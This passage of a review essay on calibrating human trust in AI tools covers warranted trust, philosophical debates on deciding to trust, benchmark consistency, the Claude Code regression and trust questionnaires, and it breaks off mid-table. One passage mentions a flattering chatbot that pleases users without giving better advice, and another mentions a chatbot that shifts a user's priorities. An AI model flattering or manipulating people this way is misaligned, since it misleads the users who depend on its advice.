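The thinner notion also allows a test of whether trust is warranted, which for Jacovi and colleagues means that the system's trustworthiness causes the trust. Suppose two doctors use the skin tool and correctly expect it to be right 80% of the time. The first has followed its results, while the second is impressed by its elegant screen. Both are calibrated, but only the first doctor's trust is warranted. If an update lowers the tool's accuracy to 50%, the first doctor will eventually notice, but the second may go on expecting 80%.

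To tell such cases apart, the researchers propose measuring trust, changing the system's real quality, and measuring trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. The US Army's live-fire drone event had a similar design, but it compared groups of soldiers instead of changing the system for the same people.

This procedure tests resolution better than calibration. A third doctor might expect the tool to be 95% accurate before the update and 65% accurate after it. Her trust would fall by exactly as much as the tool's accuracy, but it would be 15 points too high both times. The procedure can also wrongly fail a sensible person. Someone who read an accurate test report has warranted trust in the tool. If an experimenter then secretly damages it, that trust won't change until the person sees some evidence, so a fair test has to allow time for that.

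### Deciding to trust

Even with goodwill out of the way, it may be impossible to adopt trust on instruction. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that people trust someone because of reasons to think that person trustworthy, and can't do so merely because trust would be useful or because somebody requires it. Applied to an AI tool, the argument is:

1. Fully trusting a tool to give the right answer involves believing that it will.
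2. People can't believe something for reasons that they don't take to bear on whether it is true.
3. An order to trust the tool, or a benefit from trusting it, has no bearing on whether its answer is right.
4. So nobody can fully trust a tool just because a standard tells them to.

Richard Holton argued in 1994 that people can decide to trust. His example is the trust circle, an exercise in drama classes. One person stands in the middle with eyes closed, spins until disoriented, and falls backwards for the others to catch. Holton says that before you fall, it feels as though you are deciding whether to trust the others, and that you may decide to trust them while quite uncertain that they will catch you.

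Hieronymi replies by distinguishing two possible cases. In the first, the person considers whether the others will catch them and concludes that they will. In the second, the person remains in doubt but falls anyway, perhaps to build a better relationship with the group. She calls this entrusting and regards it as less than full trust. Suppose a man and a woman agree to meet for dinner, and he learns that she has received a more attractive invitation. He doubts that she will come but goes to the restaurant anyway. When she arrives and hears about his doubts, she is unlikely to feel that he trusted her.

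Her other example is closer to the position of someone reading an AI's answer. An accused friend says she is innocent and asks you to trust her. She wants you to believe her, not just act as if she were innocent. Holton thinks you can come to believe what she says by deciding to trust her to speak truthfully. Hieronymi objects that such a belief would be unstable. You would have reason to give it up once you recognised that it came from your wish to trust her and not from anything that bore on her innocence.

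Hieronymi was writing about trust between people, and by her standards most trust in AI isn't trust. Someone who believes a friend only because the friend's statements are statistically reliable is treating the friend "like a good thermometer". That would insult a friend, but it is a sensible way to treat a diagnostic tool. Her argument about belief therefore applies to AI without the complications about betrayal. The doctor can't make herself expect 80% accuracy just because the hospital wants her to, but she can come to expect it because the tool was right for 80 of the last 100 patients.

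A standard that supplies evidence therefore changes trust in the usual way. It can require the vendor to publish test results and leave the doctor to draw the conclusion. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on test results as, in essence, trust in the evaluation. The results wouldn't justify much trust unless the vendor showed that the test photographs resembled those the doctor's patients will bring in.

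A standard that prescribes a level of trust can also be evidence for that level. If a competent committee tested the tool and announced that doctors should expect it to be right 80% of the time, doctors would have good reason to expect that, because the announcement would be expert testimony. It would lose its effect if doctors learned that the committee had chosen the number to encourage adoption. Stanton and Jensen's draft for NIST aimed to encourage adoption.

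An order can change reliance even without evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks poorly of the tool, but her hospital orders her to follow it on sharp photographs and use her own judgement on blurred ones. She will diagnose 87 of 100 patients correctly, instead of the 60 she would get right alone, even if her opinion of the tool doesn't change. In Hieronymi's terms, she entrusts her patients to the tool. Such an order may be all the hospital needs for a predictable task. But it covers only the situations its writers foresaw, and a doctor who doesn't understand when the tool fails can't improvise in others.

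The argument is also limited because it shows only that people can't adopt trust at will. Others can still change it for them. The Army trained Patriot crews to trust their system, and in several experiments a label was enough to raise people's trust. Hieronymi accepts that people can cause beliefs in themselves indirectly. A vendor with a good designer might well raise users' average trust to a chosen level, but trust produced this way would fail Jacovi and colleagues' test.

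Evidence isn't always enough either. Nguyen describes beginner climbers who have read that modern ropes don't break in normal use but still can't stop worrying halfway up a wall. One training method has them jump repeatedly from a little above their last anchor point until falling bores them. A doctor who has read an AI tool's accuracy figures may similarly need practice with real cases before she acts on those figures, so a standard that covered only the instruction manual might not change much.

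O'Neill, as Ryan quotes her, expects competent people with the same evidence to agree on how reliable someone is, but not on whether to trust them. If that holds for machines, a standard could reasonably aim to get two doctors to give similar estimates of an AI tool's accuracy. Requiring them to be equally willing to depend on it would be harder to justify, since one may have more experience of her own to rely on.

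### Trust without checking

Nguyen describes trust, whether in people, ropes or software, as "an attitude of not questioning" that they will do their job. A person who trusts the ground walks without thinking about it. The same person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes still relies on the ground but tests each step. Nguyen noticed this difference between trust and reliance after another driver hit his car head-on. He relied on other drivers as much as before, and his opinion of their goodwill hadn't changed, but he could no longer stop worrying about them.

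People need to trust without questioning because their attention is limited. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. If each of them stopped to ask whether the other had made a mistake, the list would save them little effort.

This account suggests an argument against calibration. The main benefit of trust is that it lets people stop checking, but to keep their trust matched to a system's performance, they must keep checking that performance. So the more carefully they calibrate, the less they benefit from trusting. *Designing AI for Appropriation Will Calibrate Trust* (Zhang, Liu and Butz, 2023) cites studies suggesting that this is a problem in practice, because clinicians and pilots often don't want to judge an AI's output case by case or don't have the capacity to do so.

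The weak point is the assumption that matching trust to performance requires constant checking. Nguyen himself acknowledges that people can question a source in general while accepting the specific things it tells them. His example is a researcher who studies the failures of human memory, including her own, but doesn't doubt her memory of breakfast. People can also question something thoroughly before they trust it, and an occasional doubt needn't destroy that trust.

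The skin tool shows how much checking this could save. Suppose the doctor needs two minutes to examine a photograph properly. Examining all 100 would take 200 minutes. If she has learned that the tool is good on sharp photographs and poor on blurred ones, she can accept its answers on the 75 sharp ones and examine only the 25 blurred ones, which takes 50 minutes. She still gets 87 diagnoses right. She has to notice whether each photograph is blurred, but she doesn't have to reconsider her trust in the tool for each patient.

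Trust in Nguyen's sense also comes in degrees, because people differ in how strong a reason they need before they start asking questions. Calibration could then mean adjusting that threshold. A doctor using an excellent tool might check it only when its answer contradicted something obvious, while a doctor using a mediocre one would check at the first sign of trouble.

Occasional checking fails when a system changes between checks, and people who have stopped asking questions are unlikely to notice the change. Nguyen thinks this vulnerability can't be separated from the efficiency of not asking. He gives the example of Google Search, which depends on components from many sources and can change without its users knowing. He calls people who adopt such systems too eagerly "technologically gullible".

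An institution can do this checking for its users. Each month, the hospital could compare 100 of the tool's answers with later biopsies or specialists' opinions. If the tool is still 80% accurate, the sample will usually contain between 72 and 88 correct answers. The hospital would easily notice a fall to 50%, and could warn its doctors or withdraw the tool. It would probably miss a fall to 77%, though that would do less harm. The doctors could work without constantly suspecting the tool, as long as the hospital did its checks and told them the results.

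This division of labour doesn't suit everyone. The AI Act's clause on automation bias comes close to requiring human overseers not to trust in Nguyen's sense. That is reasonable for people whose job is to catch mistakes, but it would be a poor rule for people using a calendar app.

Zhang and colleagues suggest making checking easier in another way, by having AI provide smaller pieces of help instead of finished answers. They describe Elicit, a tool that helps people judge a scientific paper. It answers questions such as how many participants a study had, and links each answer to the paper so that users can verify it. A single score for the paper's trustworthiness would be much harder to check. They also describe a design for pilots that points out noteworthy facts about nearby airports during a normal flight, so that the pilots are better prepared for an emergency. Zhang and colleagues expect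 people to learn a system's strengths and weaknesses by working with it like this, and so to calibrate their trust as a side effect. This is a position paper, and the prediction still needs to be tested in an experiment. The pilots also wanted recommendations from the AI as well as these facts.

### Trusting as a process

*Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) goes further and questions calibration as a goal. It argues that the aim is not to maximise trust or "to even calibrate trust", but to support a process of trusting through responsive automation. John Lee, who also co-wrote the 2004 review with See, knows the idea of calibration well and did much to spread it. That is a reason to take the criticism seriously, though it doesn't show that he was wrong in 2004. The 2023 paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment.

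Chiou and Lee argue that calibration suits a person who supervises a machine with a fixed job and has to decide when to step in. As automation becomes more capable, it works alongside people, each influences the other, and their goals may conflict. The amount of trust that makes sense then depends partly on what each side does next, so an accurate level of trust at one moment doesn't guarantee that the person and the automation will cooperate well or recover from a surprise. Chiou and Lee therefore recommend that designers focus more on how the system responds to people than on the level of trust.

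Suppose the skin tool is changed to ask for another photograph when the first is blurred, and 20 of the 25 patients with blurred photographs then provide a sharp one. The tool now has 95 sharp photographs and, at 96% accuracy, gets about 91 right. The doctor judges the remaining five herself and gets three right, for a total of 94. With the old tool, the total was only 87, even with good calibration and resolution.

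But the doctor still needs calibrated trust to use the new version. She has to know to accept its answers on sharp photographs, and she has to judge whether it can recognise blurred ones. If it fails to recognise half of the blurred ones, she will follow bad advice with more confidence than before. Responsiveness can make a system more reliable, but somebody still has to find out how reliable it is.

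Responsiveness is also hard to measure. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, acknowledge the criticism that the relational view needs turning into something testable, and have begun to do so with funding from the US Department of Defense. (Jessica Lee is a different researcher from John Lee.) They propose five criteria:

| Criterion | What the machine should do |
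|---|---|
| Ability | Have the resources for its task, and say promptly when it lacks them |
| Human-centred | Anticipate a person's needs and notice when they miss a signal |
| Collaboration | Make clear who does what, and take the initiative when appropriate |
| Contextualisation | Monitor its surroundings and changes in its own capabilities |
| Prioritisation | Put shared goals first, even when they conflict with those of the person using it |

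The criteria come from 15 known problems in work with machines. A literature search then identified 315 highly relevant articles to check them against. The articles examined so far substantially support each criterion, though they support some of the detailed items more than others. The next steps are to write a scoring sheet and test it on people, so nobody yet knows whether a high score predicts better decisions.

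Two of the criteria, anticipating a person's preferences and putting shared goals first, could have opposite effects on trust. A system that anticipates a person's preferences may please them without giving better advice, as a flattering chatbot does. Anyone scoring the system would have to distinguish useful responses from merely agreeable ones, which requires some knowledge of the right answer. Putting shared goals first might lower a user's trust for good reason. If a hospital's system prioritizes cutting waiting times, a doctor who wants longer appointments for difficult cases should expect it to work against her at times.

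The relational view does give a reason not to describe trust with a single number. Jacovi and colleagues cite Hoffman's work to show that people can trust a system in one context and not in another, and they take this as support for treating trust as having several dimensions. Nguyen also distinguishes distrust, in which a person actively questions something, from having no settled attitude towards it. A scale from 0 to 1 puts both near the bottom. Since a person's trust can be mixed in this way and can change during a task, a standard would have to measure trust in particular contracts at particular times, which is more laborious but not impossible.

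O'Neill observes that being trustworthy helps people gain trust but doesn't guarantee it, and that deceivers gain trust too. This is a reason for a standard to aim at something other than the amount of trust. A rule that required a certain level of trust would penalise an honest vendor whose users were wary after bad experiences elsewhere, and reward a merely persuasive one. Ryan similarly wants more effort to go into making the organisations behind AI trustworthy, and a standard can set requirements for those organisations directly.

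## Is there a true level of trustworthiness for trust to match?

A standard that doesn't try to change users' attitudes still has to establish how much trust a system deserves. This is easy in the skin tool example, because the tool's accuracy is known and stays the same until somebody updates the tool. The accuracy of real systems depends on the task, the settings and even the wording of a question, and it can change overnight. For some decisions, nobody can say what the right answer would have been.

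### One score for many tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four near-copies, which need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers put each question to each model six times.

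The five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used the six tries to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

The first figure matters more to somebody with a single question, and the second to a company that wants to automate a routine check. Neither measures how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. People who tried the original question in each group, without calculators or other tools, got 90.8% right. The best models scored higher than that on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent the people were.

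The models' mistakes cluster. If a model got 3% of its answers wrong purely at random, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, well short of the observed 86%. A model must therefore be almost always right on most questions and usually wrong on a few. Users would struggle to tell which are which, since a question the model gets wrong can look just like the ones it gets right. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three combined in 11 of 324.

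A model's trustworthiness also depends on its settings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers. At high effort, it was fully consistent on 97.5% of the question groups about mathematics and following procedures, and on 69.9% of those about pictures. At low effort, the figures were 55.1% and 66.8%. A user who had learned at high effort to trust the model more with mathematics and procedures than with pictures would have the order wrong at low effort.

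People can't safely decide how much to trust an AI by how difficult a task seems to them. Kelly and colleagues found that their human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models, so people who trust an AI most on tasks they find easy may be relying on it where it performs worst.

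Broader scores hide similar differences. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A high score also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. The research group behind the index tried six models on its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the group's standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index.

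An average also doesn't show how a system fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that two AI agents can have the same success rate when one makes harmless formatting errors and the other deletes files. (Agents carry out tasks by taking actions, such as issuing refunds or changing bookings.) One agent may fail only on certain tasks, which people learn to avoid giving it, while another fails unpredictably. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably might be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

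The obvious remedy is to give a separate figure for each task and setting, which is what Lee and See meant by specificity. This answers most of the objection, because variation shows that a system has many levels of trustworthiness, which is a reason to reject a single score but not calibration itself. But the number of figures grows quickly. A user of one model with two effort settings would need eight to cover the four broad kinds of question in Kelly and colleagues' test. Rabanser and colleagues also found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could affect an agent's performance, and no rating could list every wording.

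### Ratings that go out of date

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the problem to three changes. According to the trade site LeadDev, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March to make it respond faster. On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning mid-session, which made it seem forgetful. On 16 April, a new instruction limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools, which measurably reduced the quality of its code. Anthropic reversed the instruction four days later.

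InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the underlying model stayed the same throughout, so a tester who reached it through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong. Each change also affected a different share of users on its own schedule, so two people using Claude Code on the same day could have had tools of different quality. A single rating for Claude Code would have been too high for some users and about right for others.

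Updates can also make a rating too low. At their highest effort settings, Claude Fable 5.1 was fully consistent on 49.7% of Kelly and colleagues' question groups and Claude Fable 5.2 on 73.7%, so somebody who relied on the older figure would undertrust the newer model. Users may not know that they have switched models. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests, requests for one retired model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, were already going to its successor.

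A rating therefore needs to state the version, the settings and the date of the test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time to see whether a system's reliability "silently degrades". The hospital that checks 100 of the skin tool's answers each month would soon notice a lasting fall in accuracy, but a four-day fault could easily begin and end between checks. A vendor could avoid the problem by freezing the version, but it would then have to withhold improvements.

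### Why matching is a poor rule for action

Suppose a system's accuracy is stable and known to everyone. An AI tool answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working alone answers 70. Their mistakes are independent, meaning the tool is equally accurate on the questions the person gets right and those the person gets wrong. Both are right on 56 questions, only the tool on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6.

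The person correctly believes that the tool is right 80% of the time. As with the doctor and the skin tool, she gets fewer answers right if she follows it on a random 80 of the 100 questions to match that figure (64 + 14 = 78) than if she follows it every time (80). If she could pick the right answer whenever she or the tool had it, she would get 94.

The idea of matching reliance to accuracy, which psychologists call probability matching, has a history in the field, though not everyone who writes about calibration recommends it. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability. In that study, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability more accurately but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

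Her trust affects the answer only when she and the tool disagree, which happens on 38 questions. The tool is right on 24 of those, or 63%. She correctly believes that it is right 80% of the time overall, but that figure overstates its accuracy on the questions where she has to choose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts reliance only over such disagreements.

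To do better than 80, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the tool. Suppose she overrules it 14 times and is right 10 times. She gains 10 correct answers and loses 4, for a total of 86. If she instead picked 14 of the disagreements at random, she would gain about 5 and lose about 9, for a total of 76. Her belief about the tool's average accuracy is the same in both cases, so the totals differ because of what she knows about individual questions.

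The most she can gain also depends on how her mistakes overlap with the tool's, even if she still averages 70% and the tool 80%. If she is right only on questions that the tool also gets right, she can score at most 80 by choosing between their answers. If she is right on all 20 questions that the tool gets wrong, she could score 100 by always choosing the correct answer.

An AI could help by stating how confident it is in each answer, if its confidence is higher when it is right. Rabanser and colleagues found that in recent models, agents' average confidence had come closer to their success rates. But on one of their two benchmarks, a set of general tasks such as web research, the agents had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. A tool that was right 80% of the time and reported 80% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence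 would not help users decide which answers to reject.

Average accuracy still matters for choosing a default. If the person has no information about individual questions, she should follow the tool every time if it is more accurate than she is, and otherwise never. If she thinks the tool is 95% accurate, she follows it every time and her mistake does no harm. If she thinks it is 65% accurate, she works alone and gets 10 fewer answers right. Both beliefs are wrong by 15 points, so a standard that scored people by the size of the error would treat them as equally bad.

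Defenders of calibration can fairly reply that Lee and See paired it with resolution, so the arithmetic is an objection only to standards that ignore resolution. A more useful target would be the tool's accuracy on the kind of case the person is facing, compared with her own accuracy on such cases.

### Decisions without an answer key

All these calculations assume that someone can check whether an answer is correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have taken trust calibration from industrial automation, where it worked well, and applied it to decisions that nobody can check in this way.

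Benk and Sokol ask the reader to imagine a hiker at a fork in an unfamiliar trail, with fog over both paths and a thunderstorm approaching. The hiker could pick a path, wait for the fog to clear, seek higher ground, turn back or ask somebody with more experience. Instead, the hiker consults an AI tool, which recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees for shelter from the rain, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Benk and Sokol ask whether the decision was good because the recommendation was trustworthy, or bad because of the injury.

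Benk and Sokol's answer draws on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people can list the possible outcomes. Benk and Sokol call this risk when people also know the probabilities, as in a bet on dice, and ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown but somebody could find them out. In a large-world problem, people don't know all the possible outcomes, or even everything about their present situation, and have no way to find out. Benk and Sokol use the word uncertainty only for this. The usual mathematics of rational choice, which weighs each outcome by its probability, applies only to small worlds. Leonard Savage, who helped create that mathematics, thought it "ridiculous" to use it elsewhere.

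Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration depends on three assumptions that fail in large-world problems. One is that there is an oracle, something that can tell whether the AI's output was correct. A map can show a hiker which path is shorter, but the hiker has no oracle for which path will be faster in a storm or which will avoid an injury.

Calibrating trust also requires a stable standard for judging the AI's advice. A path stays the same length when a hiker uses a tool to estimate it, but an AI can change what its users believe or want, and so change the standard by which they judge its advice. Suppose a chatbot persuades somebody over several weeks that independence matters more than income, then advises them to leave a secure job. A year later, they are poorer but happier. It is hard to say whether the advice should be judged by their old priorities, under which it was bad, or their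 new ones, under which it was good.

Finally, the frame of the decision (its goals, options and possible consequences) has to be settled in advance. The hiking tool compared two paths by length, without considering shelter or the option of turning back. A hiker who asks only whether to trust the tool's answer won't notice those omissions.

For Benk and Sokol, trusting an AI is only one way to deal with not knowing what to do. They borrow a list of strategies from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who studied how people decide how to decide. The examples below apply it to hiking, and most are invented:

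| Strategy | What a hiker might do |
|---|---|
| Rule | Always take the fastest route when it rains |
| Heuristic | Take the path that looks more worn |
| Presumption | Assume that a marked path is safe until the markers stop |
| Standard | Hike "responsibly", and judge what that means at the time |
| Routine | Walk the same trail every weekend |
| Small step | Try one path for five minutes, then reconsider |
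| Picking | Toss a coin |
| Delegating | Let a companion, a guide or an AI tool choose |

Calibrating trust helps people judge whether an AI deserves to be trusted with a decision, but not whether delegating the decision is wiser than, say, taking a small step that they can reverse. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people make that comparison and, before that, work out what they are trying to achieve. A tool designed this way might ask the hiker whether speed or shelter matters more before it compared any paths.

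They believe many experiments miss all this because researchers turn a large-world problem into a small one so they can score it. Participants accept or reject single recommendations, and the researchers check their choices against an answer key. But in real decisions, the hard part is often working out the options and goals.

One reply is that calibration only needs a better formalisation. Guo and colleagues' framework, for instance, compares people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. Benk and Sokol answer that this requires known values for every outcome and an agreed benchmark, which are the small-world assumptions they object to. They say the framework works well "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled". Jessica Hullman and colleagues want experimenters to specify decision problems more fully. Benk and Sokol likewise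 think they have identified the right problem, but that their solution excludes the most interesting cases.

The hiking story is a weaker example than Benk and Sokol need. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the hiker could trust the tool to fulfil one contract, finding the shorter path, but not another, finding the safer one. Mountain rescue records might show how often people get hurt on each path in the rain, which would make part of the problem a small-world one. The hiker's mistake would then be ordinary overtrust, since they relied on the tool for something it didn't assess. But Benk and Sokol's answer to the formalisers still holds, because a model can include only the consequences that somebody thought of, and rescue records would not help a person whose priorities are changing.

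Benk and Sokol suggest judging a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable, but they offer no experiment and no measure to replace calibration. They admit that judging decisions this way is hard. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, however sound the reasoning. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is valuable for well-defined problems but object that researchers use it for everything.

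### Where a usable target remains

A target for trust is usable when people agree on what counts as a right answer, somebody can find out what it was, and the tests cover the version people use and the conditions they use it in. Skin diagnosis meets these requirements fairly well. A biopsy can show whether the tool was right, and the hospital can keep separate figures for sharp and blurred photographs. The question of whether a Patriot radar track was a missile or a friendly aircraft also has a definite answer, but the tests covered too few of the conditions the crews met in Iraq.

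Programming tools have a level of trustworthiness for trust to match, but it may not stay the same for long. Engineers can run the code and see whether it works, at least for the faults they think to test for. But a reliability figure from February might have misled users of Claude Code in March.

The trustworthiness of a hiring tool is harder to establish. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed, so it can check only some of the tool's judgements. It may also be unclear what the tool should aim for, because people disagree about what makes a list of candidates fair.

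Advice about how to live gives a standard the least to measure, though such advice usually contains some checkable facts. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move abroad, testers can measure how often it gets visa rules and tax rates right, and users can calibrate their trust in those answers. A standard could also require the chatbot to ask about the person's goals and mention alternatives, such as a trial stay. But nobody could give a percentage for how much to trust its recommendation on whether to move.

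## How can trust and reliance be measured?

Checking whether people's trust in a tool is calibrated requires measuring how much they trust it, as well as how accurate it is. Researchers either ask people about their trust or watch what they do with the system's advice. Asking is far more common. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires.

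### The Jian scale

The most widely used questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automation in general. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust and seven express trust. Jian and colleagues found that the two kinds of rating were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) They concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into one score.

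The scale was less well tested than its popularity suggests. Experts who reviewed it for George Mason University's database of scales point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words, but the finished scale consists of statements. Jian and colleagues never reported how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements at all. Later researchers have added to the problem by rewording the scales they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes, and few check afterwards whether the scale still works.

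Validating a questionnaire means testing whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Answers to related questions should be consistent with each other, but consistency alone proves little, since 12 questions about whether people liked a robot's colour would also get consistent answers. The answers should also fall into the groups that the theory predicts. Scores should correlate with those for similar attitudes and much less with those for unrelated ones, and they should differ where trust ought to differ, for instance between a good system and a bad one.

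Scharowski and colleagues ran these tests on the Jian scale with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked properly in one video and failed in the other. The working chatbot stated that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the failing one stated that the sky is brown. The working car drove safely through a city, while the failing one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

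The scale easily distinguished good AI from bad. On the trust statements, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00, while the good car averaged 4.10 and the bad one 2.06. But people's answers did not fit a single score for trust and distrust well enough. The researchers tested this with confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well answers fit a structure chosen in advance. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is acceptable, one combined factor scored 0.887, while separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.952. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, whereas perfect opposites would have a correlation of −1. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend two separate scores and strongly advise against combining them.

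In an invented example, a newcomer to a chatbot has no strong opinion of it, and averages 2 on the trust statements and 1.2 on the distrust statements. An experienced user trusts it to write poems but always checks its scientific references, and averages 5 on trust and 5.4 on distrust. Once the distrust ratings are reversed, both people get a combined score of exactly 4, which hides the fact that the newcomer knows almost nothing about the chatbot while the experienced user may be very well calibrated.

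Trust and distrust may not be separate attitudes. Even with two factors, the answers missed one of the three thresholds for a good fit that Scharowski and colleagues had set. They also acknowledge that people sometimes misread negative statements, which could create a second factor through wording alone. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two groups of statements but kept the single score, partly because answers to all 12 statements were so consistent. That reason is weak, because two separate but strongly related attitudes would also produce consistent answers. In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) also reanalysed existing trust data with two factors.

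Results from different questionnaires may not be comparable either. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jian scale with another scale for trust in automation and concluded that they measure different things. If one vendor used the Jian scale and a competitor used the other, a buyer could not tell whose customers trusted their product more.

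### Three questions instead of twelve

Twelve questions are too many to ask in the middle of a task, so McGrath and colleagues looked for a shorter version. In two studies, 540 people read descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan and an app that diagnoses illness. Some read about a system that performed well or treated users fairly, and others about one that didn't. The researchers kept the three statements that worked best, which cover people's confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether they can trust it.

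A test of this short scale, the S-TIAS, involved another 362 people, half of whom answered the full version instead. Scores on both versions were higher for better systems. Scores on the short scale also changed in response to descriptions of unfair behaviour, although none of its statements mentions fairness. The short scale would suit a study that measures trust after every tenth case to find out how quickly people react when a tool gets worse. But all three of its statements come from the trust half of the Jian scale, so the experienced chatbot user would simply look trusting.

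McGrath and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow the system's recommendation. In the first two studies, trust scores, people's backgrounds and the quality of the described system together explained more than 70% of the variation in their answers. That figure may be high partly because "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are similar statements, and people rated both within a few minutes. The researchers note that people don't always do what they intend, and call for tests against actual behaviour.

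### What counts as a high score?

A chatbot that made no mistakes scored 4.57 out of 7, but the scale can't show whether those people trusted it too little. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this question for another questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale. People rate nine statements from 1 to 5, covering a system's competence, its benevolence, its risks and the laws that protect users.

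The researchers borrowed their method from work on usability, where others had matched scores on a questionnaire to words such as "poor" and "excellent". They showed short videos about facial recognition for police to 711 people and about payment by face to 227. Participants filled in the questionnaire and also described their trust in words, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Beltrão and colleagues merged the seven descriptions into four groups whose scores clearly differed, then used the scores of the lowest and highest groups to set the limits:

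| Average score | Proposed interpretation |
|---|---|
| 2.30 or less | Undertrust |
| 2.31 to 3.60 | Adequate |
| 3.61 or more | Overtrust |

These bands depend only on how people feel. If users of an excellent tool and users of a terrible one both average 3, both groups' trust counts as adequate. People who score 4 count as overtrusting even when the system deserves that score. The bands therefore identify moderate trust, which is calibrated only when the system is moderately trustworthy.

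The average also responds weakly to a loss of competence, because only two of the nine statements concern it. Suppose somebody's ratings average 3.56, including a 5 for each competence statement. If the system then becomes useless and both of those ratings fall to 1, the average drops to 2.67, which is still in the adequate band. Beltrão and colleagues describe the bands as a starting point for interpretation, not a norm, and ask for research on whether "adequate" scores reflect appropriate trust. A standard that adopted the bands as a pass mark would be using them in a way their designers warned against.

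Researchers keep adding questionnaires to the 60 or more that Razin and Alexander counted. Larasati (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, added a 16-statement scale for patients and other non-experts who use medical AI. The questions in a specialised scale can be more relevant, but each new scale makes studies harder to compare.

### NIST's study

NIST needed a trust scale to check the predictions of its earlier trust formula, and it chose to test existing scales instead of writing another. Its plan, *Questionnaire Exploring Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, was to recruit 1,200 members of the public through an online marketplace for small jobs and divide them into six groups of 200. All would read stories about AI systems that the public might soon use. Three groups would answer the Jian scale and three a scale by Malle. Within each set of three, one group would learn nothing about the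 systems' accuracy, one would read that it was 75%, and one that it was 99%.

This design can test whether trust scores rise with stated accuracy. If the 75% and 99% groups gave the same answers, either the scale would be insensitive or people would be ignoring the number. The groups without a figure would show what people assume when they aren't told the accuracy.

In 2025, NIST published results for the scales from two samples, one of federal employees and one of the public. In both, scores were related to the expected causes and effects of trust in ways "mostly in line with trust theory". But participants only read stories about the systems and imagined using them. A story might say that a system was "75% accurate", which a real user would have to work out from experience, often without finding out which answers were wrong. The study therefore supports using the scales to record attitudes,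 but it can't show that people with high scores would follow an AI's advice, or that they would be right to.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

To find out what people do, an experimenter can give them advice and count how often their decisions agree with it. The count is easy to make, but it can be very misleading. Suppose two groups each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them:

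| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
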